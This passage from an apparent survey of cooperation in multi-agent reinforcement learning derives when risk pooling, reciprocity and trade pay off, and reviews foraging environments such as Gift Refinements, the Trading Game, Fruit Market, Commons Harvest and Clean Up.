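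Peters and Adamou (2018), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, derive a general formula for this effect. In a short time $\Delta t$, a stock changes by the proportion

$$r = \mu\,\Delta t + \sigma\,\xi\sqrt{\Delta t},$$

where $\mu$ is the average growth rate, $\sigma$ (the volatility) sets the size of the fluctuations and $\xi$ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Successive changes multiply, so their logarithms add up. For small $r$, $\ln(1+r)$ is approximately $r - r^2/2$. The average of $r$ is $\mu\,\Delta t$ and the average of $r^2$ is approximately $\sigma^2\Delta t$, so the logarithm of the stock grows at an average rate of

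$$g_1 = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}.$$

If $N$ agents pool their stocks and divide them evenly after every step, each agent's stock changes by the average of $N$ independent values of $r$. The mean of that average is still $\mu\,\Delta t$, but its variance is only $\sigma^2\Delta t/N$. The same calculation then gives

$$g_N = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2N}.$$

Pooling therefore adds $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)$ to the growth rate. A group of two gets half of the largest possible gain, and a group of ten gets 90%.

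### A worked case

For $\mu = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 0.3$, the table shows the median of one agent's stock after 100 periods if the stock starts at 1 unit.

| Sharers | Long-run growth rate | Median stock after 100 periods | Chance of ending below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 1.65 | 43% |
| 2 | 0.0275 | 15.6 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.0455 | 94.6 | under one in a million |

The *expected* stock after 100 periods, meaning the average over all possible histories, is about 148 units in every row. Pooling brings the stock in a typical history closer to this average without changing the average itself.

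Whether pooling counts as strategic sharing therefore depends on how we measure an agent's return. Peters and Adamou argue that the expected value is the wrong measure for an agent that lives through only one history. Yaari and Solomon note that maximising the expected logarithm of wealth leads to the same choices as maximising long-run growth. But reinforcement learners usually maximise an expected sum of rewards. If the reward is the size of the stock, such a learner gains nothing by pooling, however volatile the environment is. To give it a reason to pool, the designer has to reward the logarithm of the stock, or add something else that makes a loss lower the agent's return more than an equal gain raises it, such as starvation below a minimum.

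### Why both extremes fail

Peters and Adamou compare pooling only with going alone. The derivation here is new, but it uses their growth rule. Suppose two agents start a period with equal stocks and, once the stocks have grown, each gives a fraction $x$ of its stock to the other. The variance of an agent's growth over that period is

$$\left[(1-x)^2 + x^2\right]\sigma^2.$$

The variance is $\sigma^2$ if both keep everything ($x = 0$), and it is also $\sigma^2$ if both give everything away ($x = 1$), because they have only swapped stocks. In either case, each stock depends on one agent's luck in every period, so it grows at 0.005 in the worked case. The variance is lowest at $x = 1/2$, where it is $\sigma^2/2$.

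One-sided generosity does no better. If one agent gives everything to a partner that keeps it, the giver has nothing, and the pair has a single large stock that depends on one agent's luck. That stock also grows at 0.005.

Agents can get most of the benefit by sharing less than half. In this two-agent case, giving a quarter lowers the variance to $0.625\,\sigma^2$, achieving three quarters of the possible reduction. Yaari and Solomon simulated groups in which agents closed only part of the gap between their own wealth and the group's average after each period. As agents closed more of the gap, growth quickly approached the rate under full redistribution. Larger groups needed less redistribution to avoid decline.

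### What the gain depends on

Pooling helps only if agents have bad luck at different times. Peters and Adamou let each pair of agents' shocks have a correlation of $\rho$, which changes the growth rate to

$$g = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}.$$

At $\rho = 1$ every agent has the same luck, so pooling doesn't help. At $\rho = 0.5$, ten sharers in the worked case grow at 0.025. Adding more sharers cannot raise the rate above 0.0275, which two sharers reach when their luck is independent. Foragers that live close together often face the same droughts, so adding neighbours to a pool may help less than adding one distant partner.

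If people cooperate to pool risk, independent risk should encourage cooperation more than correlated risk does. Vesely and Wengström, in *Increased cooperation in stochastic social dilemmas*, found that both kinds of risk prevented the usual decline of cooperation in a laboratory game. They conclude that risk sharing probably doesn't explain this effect, although exploratory analyses hinted that behaviour consistent with risk sharing may appear late in the game.

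Partners need to be similar too, but not very similar. Call the agent that would grow faster alone agent 1. According to Peters and Adamou, it gains by pooling with agent 2 if

$$\mu_1 - \frac{3\sigma_1^2}{4} < \mu_2 - \frac{\sigma_2^2}{4}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.3$ for both agents and $\mu_2 = 0.05$, the faster agent gains from pooling as long as $\mu_1$ is below 0.095, so it can be almost twice as productive as its partner and still benefit. If the two have the same $\mu$, the steadier agent gains as long as its partner's variance is less than three times its own.

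Growth also has to be multiplicative. Many gridworlds give an agent a point for each apple it eats, and the apples it holds don't produce more apples. Pooling random harvests in these environments makes each agent's income steadier but doesn't change the average points per step. A stock that does multiply eventually runs out of space or food, and the formula applies only while the stock can keep growing.

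Peters and Adamou also assume that pooling wastes nothing. In the worked case, two agents do better apart if combining and dividing their stocks wastes more than about 2.25% of them per period. A safe store also weakens the case for pooling. Yaari and Solomon discuss the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing how much of one's wealth to risk at a time. If a lone agent in the worked case could keep 44% of its stock where it neither grows nor shrinks, and restore that proportion every period, its growth rate would rise from 0.005 to about 0.014, which is still only half the rate for a pair of sharers.

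Agents often share only with their neighbours, not the whole group. For this case, *Cooperation dynamics in the networked geometric Brownian motion* (Stojkoski, Utkovski and colleagues, 2019) derives a growth rate of $\mu - \sigma^2\langle v^2\rangle/(2N)$, where $v$ is an agent's stock divided by the average stock and $\langle v^2\rangle$ is the mean of its square. If everyone holds the same amount, $\langle v^2\rangle$ is 1 and the result matches full pooling. If well-connected agents accumulate more, $\langle v^2\rangle$ rises and everyone's growth slows, though it stays above the rate for an agent alone. For example, ten agents with $\langle v^2\rangle = 2$ grow as fast as five who share equally.

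### Leaving the pool and free riding on it

So far, everyone who draws from the pool also contributes to it. But an agent that has just had a good period can do better for a while by leaving. Suppose two sharers start with 1 unit each, and one ends the period with 1.35 while the other has 0.75. Pooling leaves both with 1.05. If the lucky agent leaves instead, it starts about 29% ahead but then grows at 0.005 per period rather than 0.0275. At these typical growth rates, the lead lasts about 11 periods, after which the agent has less than if it had stayed.

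Larger pools grow faster, but they also make free riding more tempting. Suppose one of two agents contributes nothing while its partner keeps giving away half its stock every period. The free rider soon owns nearly everything, which about doubles its stock, but then it has nobody left to pool with. An agent in a pair where both keep sharing overtakes it after about 33 periods. In a group of ten, the free rider can absorb nine other stocks, and an agent in a group where everyone keeps sharing needs about 70 periods to overtake it. Only patient agents therefore have a reason to keep sharing.

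Fant, Mazzarisi and colleagues (2023), in *Stable cooperation emerges in stochastic multiplicative growth*, reach a similar conclusion about patience. In their model, each agent can put part of its wealth into a common fund, which is shared equally among everyone. When agents have long time horizons, each one benefits from contributing because it is protected from fluctuations. This answers the free-rider objection better than Yaari and Solomon do. Yaari and Solomon argue that a group with a defector grows more slowly than a group without one, so it loses out when groups compete for limited resources. Even if so, the defector may still do better than the other members of its own group. Their argument is stronger for a group of the smallest size that can survive, because a single defection there ruins the defector too.

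A pool can carry very few free riders. Stojkoski, Karbevski and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of cooperation in networked heterogeneous fluctuating environments*, consider a group of $N$ in which a fraction $\gamma_c$ pays in and everyone draws out equally. Paying in beats going alone only if

$$\gamma_c > \frac{1+\mu-\sigma^2/2}{1+\mu-\sigma^2/(2N)}.$$

For ten agents in the worked case, the threshold is 96%, so the pool can't support even one free rider. That free rider would take a tenth of the pool each period, while the pool grows by only 5% on average. A group needs at least 25 members to support one free rider. Without fluctuations the threshold is 100%, so no pool with a free rider is worth joining.

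The position of free riders on a network also matters. If two groups are connected only through one agent and that agent stops sharing, they become separate pools, and one can become vastly richer than the other. Stojkoski and colleagues placed free riders at random on four kinds of network. Cooperation survived the most free riders on networks where every agent had the same number of neighbours. They also let agents adjust how much they shared by comparing their growth with what they could expect from never sharing. This produced at least as much cooperation as making agents choose between sharing everything and sharing nothing.

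### Why repayment needs luck to reverse

Agents could protect themselves from free riders by giving only to those who repay. Whitlock, Davis and Yeaman (2007), in *The costs and benefits of resource sharing*, show that this works only if fortunes change often. In their model, an animal is in either a high state, where it can spare food cheaply, or a low state, where food is worth more to it. With $c$ again the giver's cost and $b$ the receiver's benefit, cheaters cannot invade a population of reciprocators if

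$$\frac{c}{b} < s^2\,m\,f.$$

Here $s$ is each animal's chance of surviving and staying nearby until the next round, $m$ is the chance that a reciprocator remembers a refusal, and $f$ is the chance that a pair with one animal in each state had those states reversed in the previous round. If both animals' states changed together, as with the seasons, neither could help the other.

Suppose survival and memory are nearly perfect and animals spend half their time in each state. If every animal's state is random in each round, $f$ is 1/4, so the recipient of a gift has to gain more than four times what the giver loses. If an animal changes state only one round in ten, $f$ falls to 1/100 and the recipient has to gain more than a hundred times what the giver loses. These numbers come from putting simple values into the formula, and they exaggerate the difficulty somewhat because the model's animals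 remember only the previous round. Whitlock and colleagues note that a longer memory would help.

They also find that reciprocity is harder to sustain between unequal partners, because both must expect to gain. Like Mazzolini and Celani, they rule out reciprocity when food is worth no more to the receiver than to the giver. They think these obstacles explain why reciprocal food sharing is rare among unrelated animals. Sharing among relatives avoids most of them, because the giver doesn't need to be repaid.

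### Giving to whoever is in need

Agents can also pool risk without keeping track of debts. Maasai herders in East Africa have a relationship called *osotua*, in which partners ask for livestock only when in need and give it if doing so does not endanger their own survival. They also have *esile*, or debt, in which the receiver must repay. *Cooperation in an Uncertain World* (Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues, 2016) compared *osotua* with *esile* in a simulation of two herders.

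Each herder starts with 70 animals and needs at least 64. Herds grow by an average of 3.4% a year, up to a maximum of 600, and occasionally suffer a disaster. Under the need-based rule, a herder with fewer than 64 animals asks for enough to get back to 64, and the partner gives as much of that as it can without falling below 64 itself. Under the debt rule, herders also ask when they fall below 64, but the lender limits the loan and refuses a partner that still owes animals.

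Herds lasted longer under the need-based rule than under the debt rule, and longer under either rule than with no exchange. The need-based rule had its greatest advantage when disasters took 20–30% of a herd, or when they struck in 5–10% of years. When disasters were very mild or very severe, the choice of rule made no difference, because all the herds survived or all of them died. Aktipis and colleagues suggest that keeping accounts works well when needs are predictable and that need-based giving works better when they are not.

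Need-based giving also left wealth more evenly distributed. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent has everything. It was 0.42 under the need-based rule, 0.52 under the debt rule and 0.58 without exchange.

Neither rule consistently beat no exchange unless partners were reliable, agreeing to at least 80% of the requests they could meet. Aktipis and colleagues call the need-based strategy "dominant", but they also compare the choice between the two rules to a Stag Hunt, in which each rule is the best reply to itself. Two need-based herders do better than two account-keepers, but need-based giving is not the best choice against every partner.

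Under the need-based rule, an agent cheats by asking when it is not in need, refusing when it could give, or taking careless risks because it knows its partner will cover the loss. An uneven balance of gifts breaks no rule. Livestock are hard to hide, so false claims of need are difficult. Herders can place animals in someone else's herd without giving up ownership, but in a census of 183 Mukogodo Maasai, the number of animals in a herder's care correlated at 0.984 with the number the herder owned. In a simulated world, the designer decides whether agents can see each other's stocks, and the need-based rule is much easier to exploit if they cannot.

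## Gifts that gain value and goods worth exchanging

In the cases so far, the benefits of sharing came later, because a fed partner can forage again or a pooled herd grows faster. A transfer can also create value immediately, either because the rules multiply whatever an agent gives or because the receiver has more use for the food than the giver does. Whether the giver benefits then depends on how often the receiver gives something back.

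### From the Trust Game to Gift Refinements

In the Trust Game, from behavioural economics, the first of two players chooses how much money to send to the second, who receives three times that amount and chooses how much to send back. If the first player sends 10, the second receives 30, and the first gains when the second returns more than 10. A second player who cares only about money keeps all 30. A first player who expects this sends nothing, and the pair ends up with 10 instead of 30.

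*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes Gift Refinements, a foraging world based on this game. It is one of more than 50 environments in Melting Pot, a suite for testing how learning agents behave with unfamiliar partners.

- Raw tokens appear at random on empty cells, and players collect them in an inventory.
- A player gives by firing a beam at another player. The giver loses one token of the rawest type it holds, and the receiver gets three tokens of the next, more refined type.
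- A token can go through this refinement only twice. After that, a gift moves it from one player to the other unchanged.
- Each player can hold up to 15 tokens of each type, and a player with a full inventory can't receive gifts.
- Eating turns all the tokens a player holds into reward at once. Every token is worth 1 point, however refined it is.

Because of the last rule, a player cannot eat part of a gift and then send back the rest, so it has to repay before it eats.

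| What happens to one raw token | Finder gets | Partner gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder eats it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Finder gives it, partner eats all three | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Partner first returns one of the three | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Partner first returns two | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Both refine fully and split the result | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Agapiou and colleagues give the 3–2 and 5–4 splits. The other rows and the conditions derived below follow from the rules. The multiplier produces the entire increase in the total.

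Suppose two players each find one raw token and can only give it or eat it. If both give, each eats 3 tokens. If both eat their own, each gets 1. If only one gives, the giver gets 0 and the other player gets 4. These are the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Leibo and colleagues use. A larger multiplier on gifts would make mutual giving more valuable, but a player would still get one more token by eating its own than by giving it away.

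### How often a gift has to come back

Suppose the partner returns one of its three tokens with probability $p$. That token triples on the way back, so the finder expects $3p$ points from giving and gets 1 from eating. Giving pays if

$$p > \frac{1}{3}.$$

If the partner never returns anything, the finder loses the point it could have had. But the partner only has to return one token in nine for the finder to break even, because gifts triple in both directions. In the Trust Game, where money triples only when the first player sends it, the second player has to return a third.

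Delayed repayment raises the threshold for $p$. If repayment takes $k$ steps, the condition becomes $3p\gamma^k > 1$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ even a partner that always repays must do so within about 110 steps. A player that gives away a once-refined token needs more than one of the resulting three back, because those three tokens no longer multiply.

The partner also needs a reason to repay, because in a single exchange it does best to eat all three tokens. Suppose instead that the finder brings a new raw token every $T$ steps, and stops giving for good if the partner fails to return one. The partner then gets 2 points per exchange if it repays, or 3 points once if it doesn't. Repaying is better if $\gamma^T > 1/3$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the exchanges must be less than about 110 steps apart.

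Full refinement is worth more, but it takes more patience if the players do it in large transfers. If the partner gives all three of its tokens before getting anything back, the finder holds nine and owes four. It could eat all nine and live on its own raw tokens from then on. Returning the four is better only if $\gamma^T > 1/2$, which means the exchanges must be fewer than 69 steps apart.

Exchanging fewer tokens at a time reduces the temptation. After the finder's first gift, the partner has three tokens. It can give one, which becomes three, and wait for the finder to return two. They can do the same with the second token, and then the partner gives the third. The finder ends up with five tokens and the partner with four after eight gifts (Agapiou and colleagues count ten). Neither player ever holds more than its final total, except that the partner has five tokens just before its last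 gift. The condition falls to $\gamma^T > 1/5$, which allows about 160 steps between exchanges.

The finder earns more here by sharing than by keeping everything or giving everything away. If its partner returns one token and then eats, the finder gets 1 point by keeping the raw token, 3 by giving it and eating what comes back, and 0 by giving away everything, including what comes back. The pair earns 5 points in total whether the finder shares or gives everything away, because a fully refined token is worth the same whoever eats it. If neither player ever ate, the total would be 0.

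### Trading around a campfire

In the Trading Game of Garbus and Pollack, gifts create value even though they do not multiply. An agent usually gathers only one of the two foods, and having both to eat raises its reward from 0.1 to 1 point per step.

Fruit grows in the two left corners of the map and greens in the two right corners, with five units in each patch. A day lasts 24 steps, long enough to clear one patch. Night also lasts 24 steps, and an agent in the dark can lose up to 10 points per step. A campfire in the middle of the map lights nine cells well enough that agents standing there avoid this penalty. The four agents therefore spend about half their time close together, with nothing to do except trade food.

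An agent eats 0.1 units of each food it holds per step, so half a unit, the amount it can put down at once, lasts five steps. An agent with only fruit gains 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 points from half a unit of greens. Giving away half a unit of fruit loses it 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 points if it later runs out, and nothing if it has more than it can eat. Each agent therefore gains 4 to 4.5 points from a swap (Garbus and Pollack estimate about 4.5). When food will run out, the swap is again a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the temptation to cheat is small. An agent that takes the other's food and keeps its own gains an extra half point but risks losing later swaps worth about 4 points each.

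Each agent learned independently with its own neural network. After about 10,000 training iterations, the agents had learned to forage by day and wait by the fire at night. They didn't trade for about another 45,000 iterations, then began to swap food, at first only half a unit over three nights. In four of five runs they settled into two pairs, and each pair exchanged about 1.5 units of fruit for 1.5 units of greens per night. This is close to the practical maximum, since agents eat some of their harvest on the way to the fire.

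All the pairs traded the same way. The partners stood on neighbouring cells, each put down half a unit of food, and then they swapped places and picked up what the other had left. Trading on a single cell would be simpler, but the distance gives an agent time to take its food back if its partner cheats.

Garbus and Pollack tested this by taking control of agents and making them cheat. Some took back their own food after the partner had put food down, and others went for the partner's food without offering any. In every pair, the partner took back its offer in time. Outsiders had more success, stealing food at least once from seven of the eight pairs. Trading also depended on who the partner was. When the researchers kept an agent's usual partner away from the fire, some of the new pairs traded nearly the maximum amount, but many didn't trade at all.

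### Tolerated theft

Biologists call it *tolerated theft* when an animal with plenty of food lets others take some because it isn't worth defending. Something similar happened in the fifth run. One agent gathered both foods and had little need to trade. Two others shared a fruit patch and both wanted greens from the fourth, which had a patch of greens to itself.

In every evaluation of the trained agents, the agent with greens put some down for one fruit holder and traded with the other while the first went to collect them. When Garbus and Pollack prevented the agent with greens from leaving this gift, the first fruit holder interfered with the trade by moving onto the cell where the other had put down its food, ready to take it.

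The comparison with animals is loose, because agents in this world can't fight over food. The agent with greens is giving another agent food to stay away. This is still strategic sharing, because the agent loses at most 0.5 points by giving away half a unit of greens, and doing so protects swaps worth about 4 points each. The gift also benefits two other agents. The behaviour appeared again in three of ten later runs with unequal food supplies, but the researchers report testing what happens without the gift only in the original run.

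### What the campfire does

To test how much the campfire matters, Garbus and Pollack lowered the maximum night penalty from 10 points to 3 and to 0, with five runs at each level. With a maximum of 3, agents stayed out after dark to gather both foods themselves. They traded less, earned less in total and lost more points to the penalty than agents facing the 10-point maximum. With no penalty, slightly more food changed hands than at 3, but agents were mostly dropping food they would never have eaten, and they got hardly anything in return.

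These results are hard to interpret because the penalty keeps agents together and also makes it less worthwhile for an agent to gather both foods alone. In the runs without a penalty, agents with different foods often came close to each other but did not swap, which suggests that spending a long time together matters in its own right.

Cooperation also needs an intermediate supply of food, as in the sharing game of Mazzolini and Celani. If there is too little food, agents eat it before they can trade. If there is too much, they can gather fruit one day and greens the next and live partly on leftovers.

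In the runs with unequal supplies, one food came in patches of six units and the other in patches of four. Early in training, agents with the plentiful food gave a lot of it away for nothing, since they lost nothing by giving away a surplus. Agents with the scarcer food gave some only in return. The exchange rate ended up close to one for one, not the three units for two that one might expect, and Garbus and Pollack do not explain why.

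### Barter in Fruit Market

A year earlier, agents in another environment had failed to learn to trade by putting food down. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) built Fruit Market for ten players with different skills and tastes. Five are Apple Farmers, which harvest two apples in one step at a ripe apple tree but have only a 5% chance per step of harvesting two bananas at a banana tree. They earn 1 point for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. The other five are Banana Farmers, whose skills and rewards are reversed.

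An Apple Farmer can live without trade, but it waits an average of 20 steps for two bananas. If it swaps one apple for one banana, it gives up 1 point and gains 8, and so does its partner. Players can post 18 different offers, from one apple for three bananas to three apples for one banana. Even a player that gives three fruit for one has a net gain of 5 points. When two players within four cells of each other post compatible offers, the program swaps the fruit immediately, so neither can take the other's fruit and leave.

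With these offers, trade developed quickly. When both kinds of tree were equally common, the agents settled on three apples for three bananas, and both roles earned about 1,000 points per episode. When apple trees were twice as common, three apples traded for only two bananas. Banana Farmers, which prefer apples, then earned nearly 2,000 points from eating them, while Apple Farmers earned just over 1,000 from bananas. The rules don't set exchange rates, so the agents learned these rates themselves.

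Differences between places can create value too. On a map where apples were common on one side and bananas on the other, with walls that agents could trade across but not walk through, prices came to differ between regions. Some agents in the middle region learned to buy fruit on one side and sell it on the other. None of the eight agents in that region did this when it had half the usual number of trees, but five did when it had a quarter as many.

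### Why agents may not learn a profitable trade

Johanson and colleagues also changed the rules to see which ones trade depended on. The most surprising was the hunger penalty. A player that has gone 30 steps without eating loses 1 point per step until it eats. Trained agents almost never incur this penalty, yet when the researchers removed it, trade disappeared and the agents earned less.

The hunger penalty gave agents a reason to carry spare fruit, and an agent has to be holding fruit to learn what an offer does. Without the penalty, agents ate their fruit almost at once and spent their time harvesting the kind they liked best. When the researchers made it impossible for farmers to harvest their preferred fruit, trade emerged even without the penalty, though more slowly.

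The penalty for walking to meet a partner has a similar effect. Each step normally takes 0.25 points from a player, and when the researchers raised this to 1 point, agents nearly stopped trading. At the higher penalty, walking seven cells cancels one player's gain from swapping one apple for one banana. Trade could still be worthwhile, since agents learned to trade at the same penalty when the map had a fixed marketplace that always made the same offers. Without the marketplace, they lacked a reliable partner to learn with. At the normal penalty, trade emerged at every trading distance tested, from 1 cell to 20, and the agents earned more in total at longer distances.

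Small changes to the exchange rules also affected trade. When the program swapped fruit only if two offers matched exactly, agents hardly traded in 4 of 14 experiments. When agents could accept a nearby offer directly, they traded more and earned more in total. Under this rule, however, Banana Farmers earned almost 1,500 points and Apple Farmers just over 1,000, even though the two roles are symmetric.

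The researchers also replaced the offers with actions for dropping fruit or giving it to the nearest player. Agents tried these a few times early in training and then stopped using them. Yet giving should pay if repayment is even moderately likely. If a gift costs the giver $c$, reaching the partner costs $d$ and a repayment is worth $v$, giving pays when

$$p > \frac{c+d}{v}.$$

The table gives the thresholds for partners that are already close together ($d = 0$).

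| World and type of transfer | Cost of gift | Value of repayment | Repayment rate needed | Protection against theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift Refinements | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | None |
| Trading Game | up to 0.5 | 4.5 | at most 1/9 | Giver can take the food back |
| Fruit Market, gifts | 1 | 8 | 1/8 | None |
| Fruit Market, offers | 1 | 8 | Repayment is certain | Program swaps the fruit |

Giving in Fruit Market is worthwhile even if partners reciprocate at a low rate, but at the start of training almost none do, so the actual rate is below that threshold. An agent that gives loses fruit and learns to stop before any partner has learned to reciprocate. Posted offers avoid the problem because a player never gives without receiving. Garbus and Pollack suggest that the campfire helps by bringing the same agents together night after night, which makes accidental gifts more likely to be reciprocated.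 Even so, their agents needed up to four days of computing to start trading reliably.

The Trading Game results come from a learning algorithm published in 2017, and the Fruit Market results from one published in 2019. When Johanson and colleagues ran Fruit Market with a 2016 algorithm instead, trade never developed, and eight of the sixteen agents never did better than an agent that stands still and starves.

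Agents around the campfire can see what their partners carry and put down. In later work, Malenfant and Richards argue that reciprocity becomes harder when agents can't observe each other's gifts, because repayment is less direct and an agent can't easily tell whether cooperation will last. They suggest that agents that can predict or influence what others do next might cope better, but they found that algorithms designed to account for other agents' learning did not always do best.

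## Foraging worlds that call for restraint or upkeep

Researchers test most methods for making learning agents cooperate in worlds where the agents draw on the same food supply. These worlds differ in what counts as defection and what makes it tempting.

| World | What defection is | Settings that change the temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Tagging the rival | Regrowth delay, length of the time-out |
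| Wolfpack | Catching prey alone | Team bonus, capture radius |
| Commons Harvest | Picking apples that a patch needs to regrow | Regrowth probabilities, number of agents |
| Clean Up | Eating without cleaning | Pollution limit, speed of pollution |
| Externality Mushrooms | Eating red mushrooms | Reward for each colour, eating times, number of agents |

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, apples grow back no matter how many others are left, so players can't ruin the supply and can only compete for it. In Leibo and colleagues' experiments, players fired more when apples regrew slowly and time-outs were long, because both conditions make removing ("tagging") the rival more valuable. If apples grow back faster than one player can pick them, a rival doesn't reduce that player's harvest, so there is no reason to fire.

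To classify the dilemma, the researchers treated policies trained in harsh settings as defectors and policies trained in mild settings as cooperators, then matched them against each other. In most settings that produced a social dilemma, it was a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both greed and fear motivate players to defect. Greed here is the wish to have all the apples. Fear arises because two aggressive players tag each other in turn, which gives each some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one gets none.

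In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a set distance (the capture radius) gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. A wolf defects by catching the prey without its partner. Suppose that takes 20 steps, and letting the partner catch up would take 10 more. Waiting then earns the wolf more per step only if the team bonus multiplies its reward by more than 1.5. A wider radius shortens the wait. In the experiments, both a larger bonus and a wider radius led to more joint captures. Depending on the settings, Wolfpack was a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or a game of Chicken (where greed applies but fear does not).

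These sweeps date from 2017 and by default used small networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, so the levels of aggression they found say little about current algorithms. Two of the findings are still useful for interpreting later experiments. First, players with a higher discount factor fired more in Gathering. Tagging costs time now and brings apples later, so patience favours it, whereas in Mazzolini and Celani's game patience favours feeding a partner. A longer horizon helps cooperation only if cooperation is what pays off later. (Patience also led to more lone captures in Wolfpack, which this explanation doesn't cover.)

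Second, larger networks made players defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by how hard each behaviour is to learn. Aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. An agent may therefore cooperate or defect partly because it hasn't learned to do the opposite well.

### Commons Harvest

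In Commons Harvest, agents can destroy the supply of apples, each worth 1 point. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) adapted the game from experiments with human players. In the version that Agapiou and colleagues describe, the probability that an empty spot grows a new apple on each step is 0.025 if at least three apples are within two cells of it, 0.005 if there are two, 0.001 if there is one and 0 if there are none.

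An example shows what these numbers mean for a harvester. In a plus-shaped patch of five spots, each spot is within range of all the others. If agents always leave the same number of apples unpicked and harvest every new one, the patch yields the following.

| Apples left standing | New apples per step | Average wait for a new apple |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.025 | 40 steps |
| 3 | 0.050 | 20 steps |
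| 2 | 0.015 | 67 steps |
| 1 | 0.004 | 250 steps |
| 0 | 0 | forever |

The group does best by leaving three apples. Suppose one agent takes one of those three, and everyone then leaves the patch alone until it recovers. The agent gains 1 apple, but recovery takes about 67 steps, in which the group would have picked 3.3 apples. If $N$ agents share the harvest equally, the agent's share of that loss is $3.3/N$, so it gains overall when at least four agents use the patch. With a discount factor of 0.99, the group's discounted loss is only about 2 apples, and three agents are enough. This is greed, since the agent gains even though all the others hold back.

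Taking the last apple in a patch with 1,500 steps left in the episode deprives the group of about 59 later apples. Even if seven agents share the patch, each loses more than 8, so nobody gains by taking the last apple if the others will leave it. But an agent that expects someone else to take it should take it first, so the motive for taking it is fear. McKee and colleagues call such apples "endangered" and note that leaving one brings a reward only if all players leave it.

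Agapiou and colleagues write that a lone agent has no incentive to take the last apple except near the end of the episode, which is true if the agent weights every step equally. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later harvest from this small patch is worth about 0.85 apples now, so even a lone agent would do better to take the last one. Larger patches recover faster and make waiting more attractive.

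The number of agents is therefore the key setting. Willis and colleagues trained agents on a map with six patches, starting with one agent and adding others in stages. With two to four agents, the apples kept growing in all five runs. With five to seven, the agents ate everything early and nothing could regrow. The researchers give the same explanation as in the example, that each agent in a larger group bears less of the loss from overharvesting. But the map stayed the same size, so each added agent also left less food for the others, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

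Small groups can still exhaust their food when their environment is disrupted. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, put two agents on an 8×8 grid with one tree of 16 apples and subjected them to disruptions. They ranked past runs by how well consumption, remaining apples, equality and regular access to food held up compared with an undisturbed run. They inferred a reward function from these rankings and used it in training. Combining it with individual rewards reduced the number of collapses.

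#### Sustainability without restraint

Perolat and colleagues trained twelve agents that could tag each other out of the game for 25 steps. For about 900 episodes the agents were clumsy and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became efficient and used up the apples about halfway through each episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. After about 1,500 episodes the harvest recovered, and it eventually rose slightly above its original level.

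The agents learned to tag each other rather than to harvest with restraint, at first when apples were scarce and later when they were more abundant too. Because some agents were always out of the game, fewer were harvesting at any time and the stock lasted. In a comparison without tagging, the agents used the apples much less sustainably. A high collective return in this game therefore does not prove that agents are leaving food for one another.

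Later versions of the game often replace the time-out with a fine. In McKee and colleagues' version, an agent loses 1 point for firing and 50 points for being hit. Results from the two versions are not interchangeable, because a fine leaves the number of harvesters unchanged and so can protect the apples only by changing how agents behave.

Tagging also lets an agent claim territory. When Perolat and colleagues let only one of the twelve agents tag, that agent kept the others out of part of the map, harvested sustainably there and collected more than they did. An owner benefits from restraint because it gets all of the later apples. However, inequality rose on maps where agents could shut each other out. Melting Pot has one variant of Commons Harvest with rooms that a single agent can defend, and another with rooms that take two agents to defend, so the two have to rely on each other not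 to overharvest. Agents could also take turns in such rooms, but Agapiou and colleagues report that they have never seen agents learn this spontaneously.

### Clean Up

In Clean Up, seven agents eat apples from an orchard that depends on a river some distance away. As pollution builds up in the river, apples grow more slowly. According to Willis and colleagues, growth stops when pollution reaches 40%. If growth falls in a straight line up to that limit, as Hughes and colleagues describe, apples grow half as fast at 20% pollution as they do when the river is clean. Each episode starts with pollution just above the limit, so no new apples grow until an agent cleans the river. Cleaning brings no reward in itself, and an agent has to leave the orchard to do it.

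The group does better when it divides its time between cleaning and eating than when it only does one. Apples don't grow if nobody cleans, and they go uneaten if everybody cleans all the time. Agapiou and colleagues report that apples grow best when two agents clean at once, which leaves five free to eat.

That doesn't make cleaning worthwhile for any particular agent. If the same two agents always clean, they earn nothing and the other five divide the whole harvest. If all seven take turns, each spends two sevenths of its time in the river, but an agent that skips its turn eats more as long as others fill in. Cleaning alone doesn't work either, because pollution normally builds up faster than one agent can remove it. Willis and colleagues had to slow the pollution for smaller groups, and they slowed apple growth in proportion. Total reward then rose steadily with the number of agents, as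 expected when apples grow faster for larger groups.

The right amount of upkeep also depends on the partners. In one Melting Pot test, three agents join four that spend much of their time cleaning and rarely eat. The newcomers can then help the group most by eating apples, and more cleaning would be wasted. A fixed rule of always cleaning fails this test even if only the collective return counts.

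### Externality Mushrooms

Overharvesting and neglecting the river do their damage later. Hughes and colleagues call such games *intertemporal* social dilemmas, because defection is always the best choice over a short enough period. In Externality Mushrooms, by contrast, the main effects on others are immediate. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2 points, divided among all agents. A blue one gives 3 points, divided among all agents except the eater. (There are also orange mushrooms, which cost the eater 0.1 points and destroy each red mushroom with probability 0.25, so agents can use them to punish.)

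With five agents, eating a green mushroom gives everyone 0.4 points, and eating a blue one gives each of the other four 0.75. Red mushrooms are the selfish option, green the shared one and blue the fully altruistic one.

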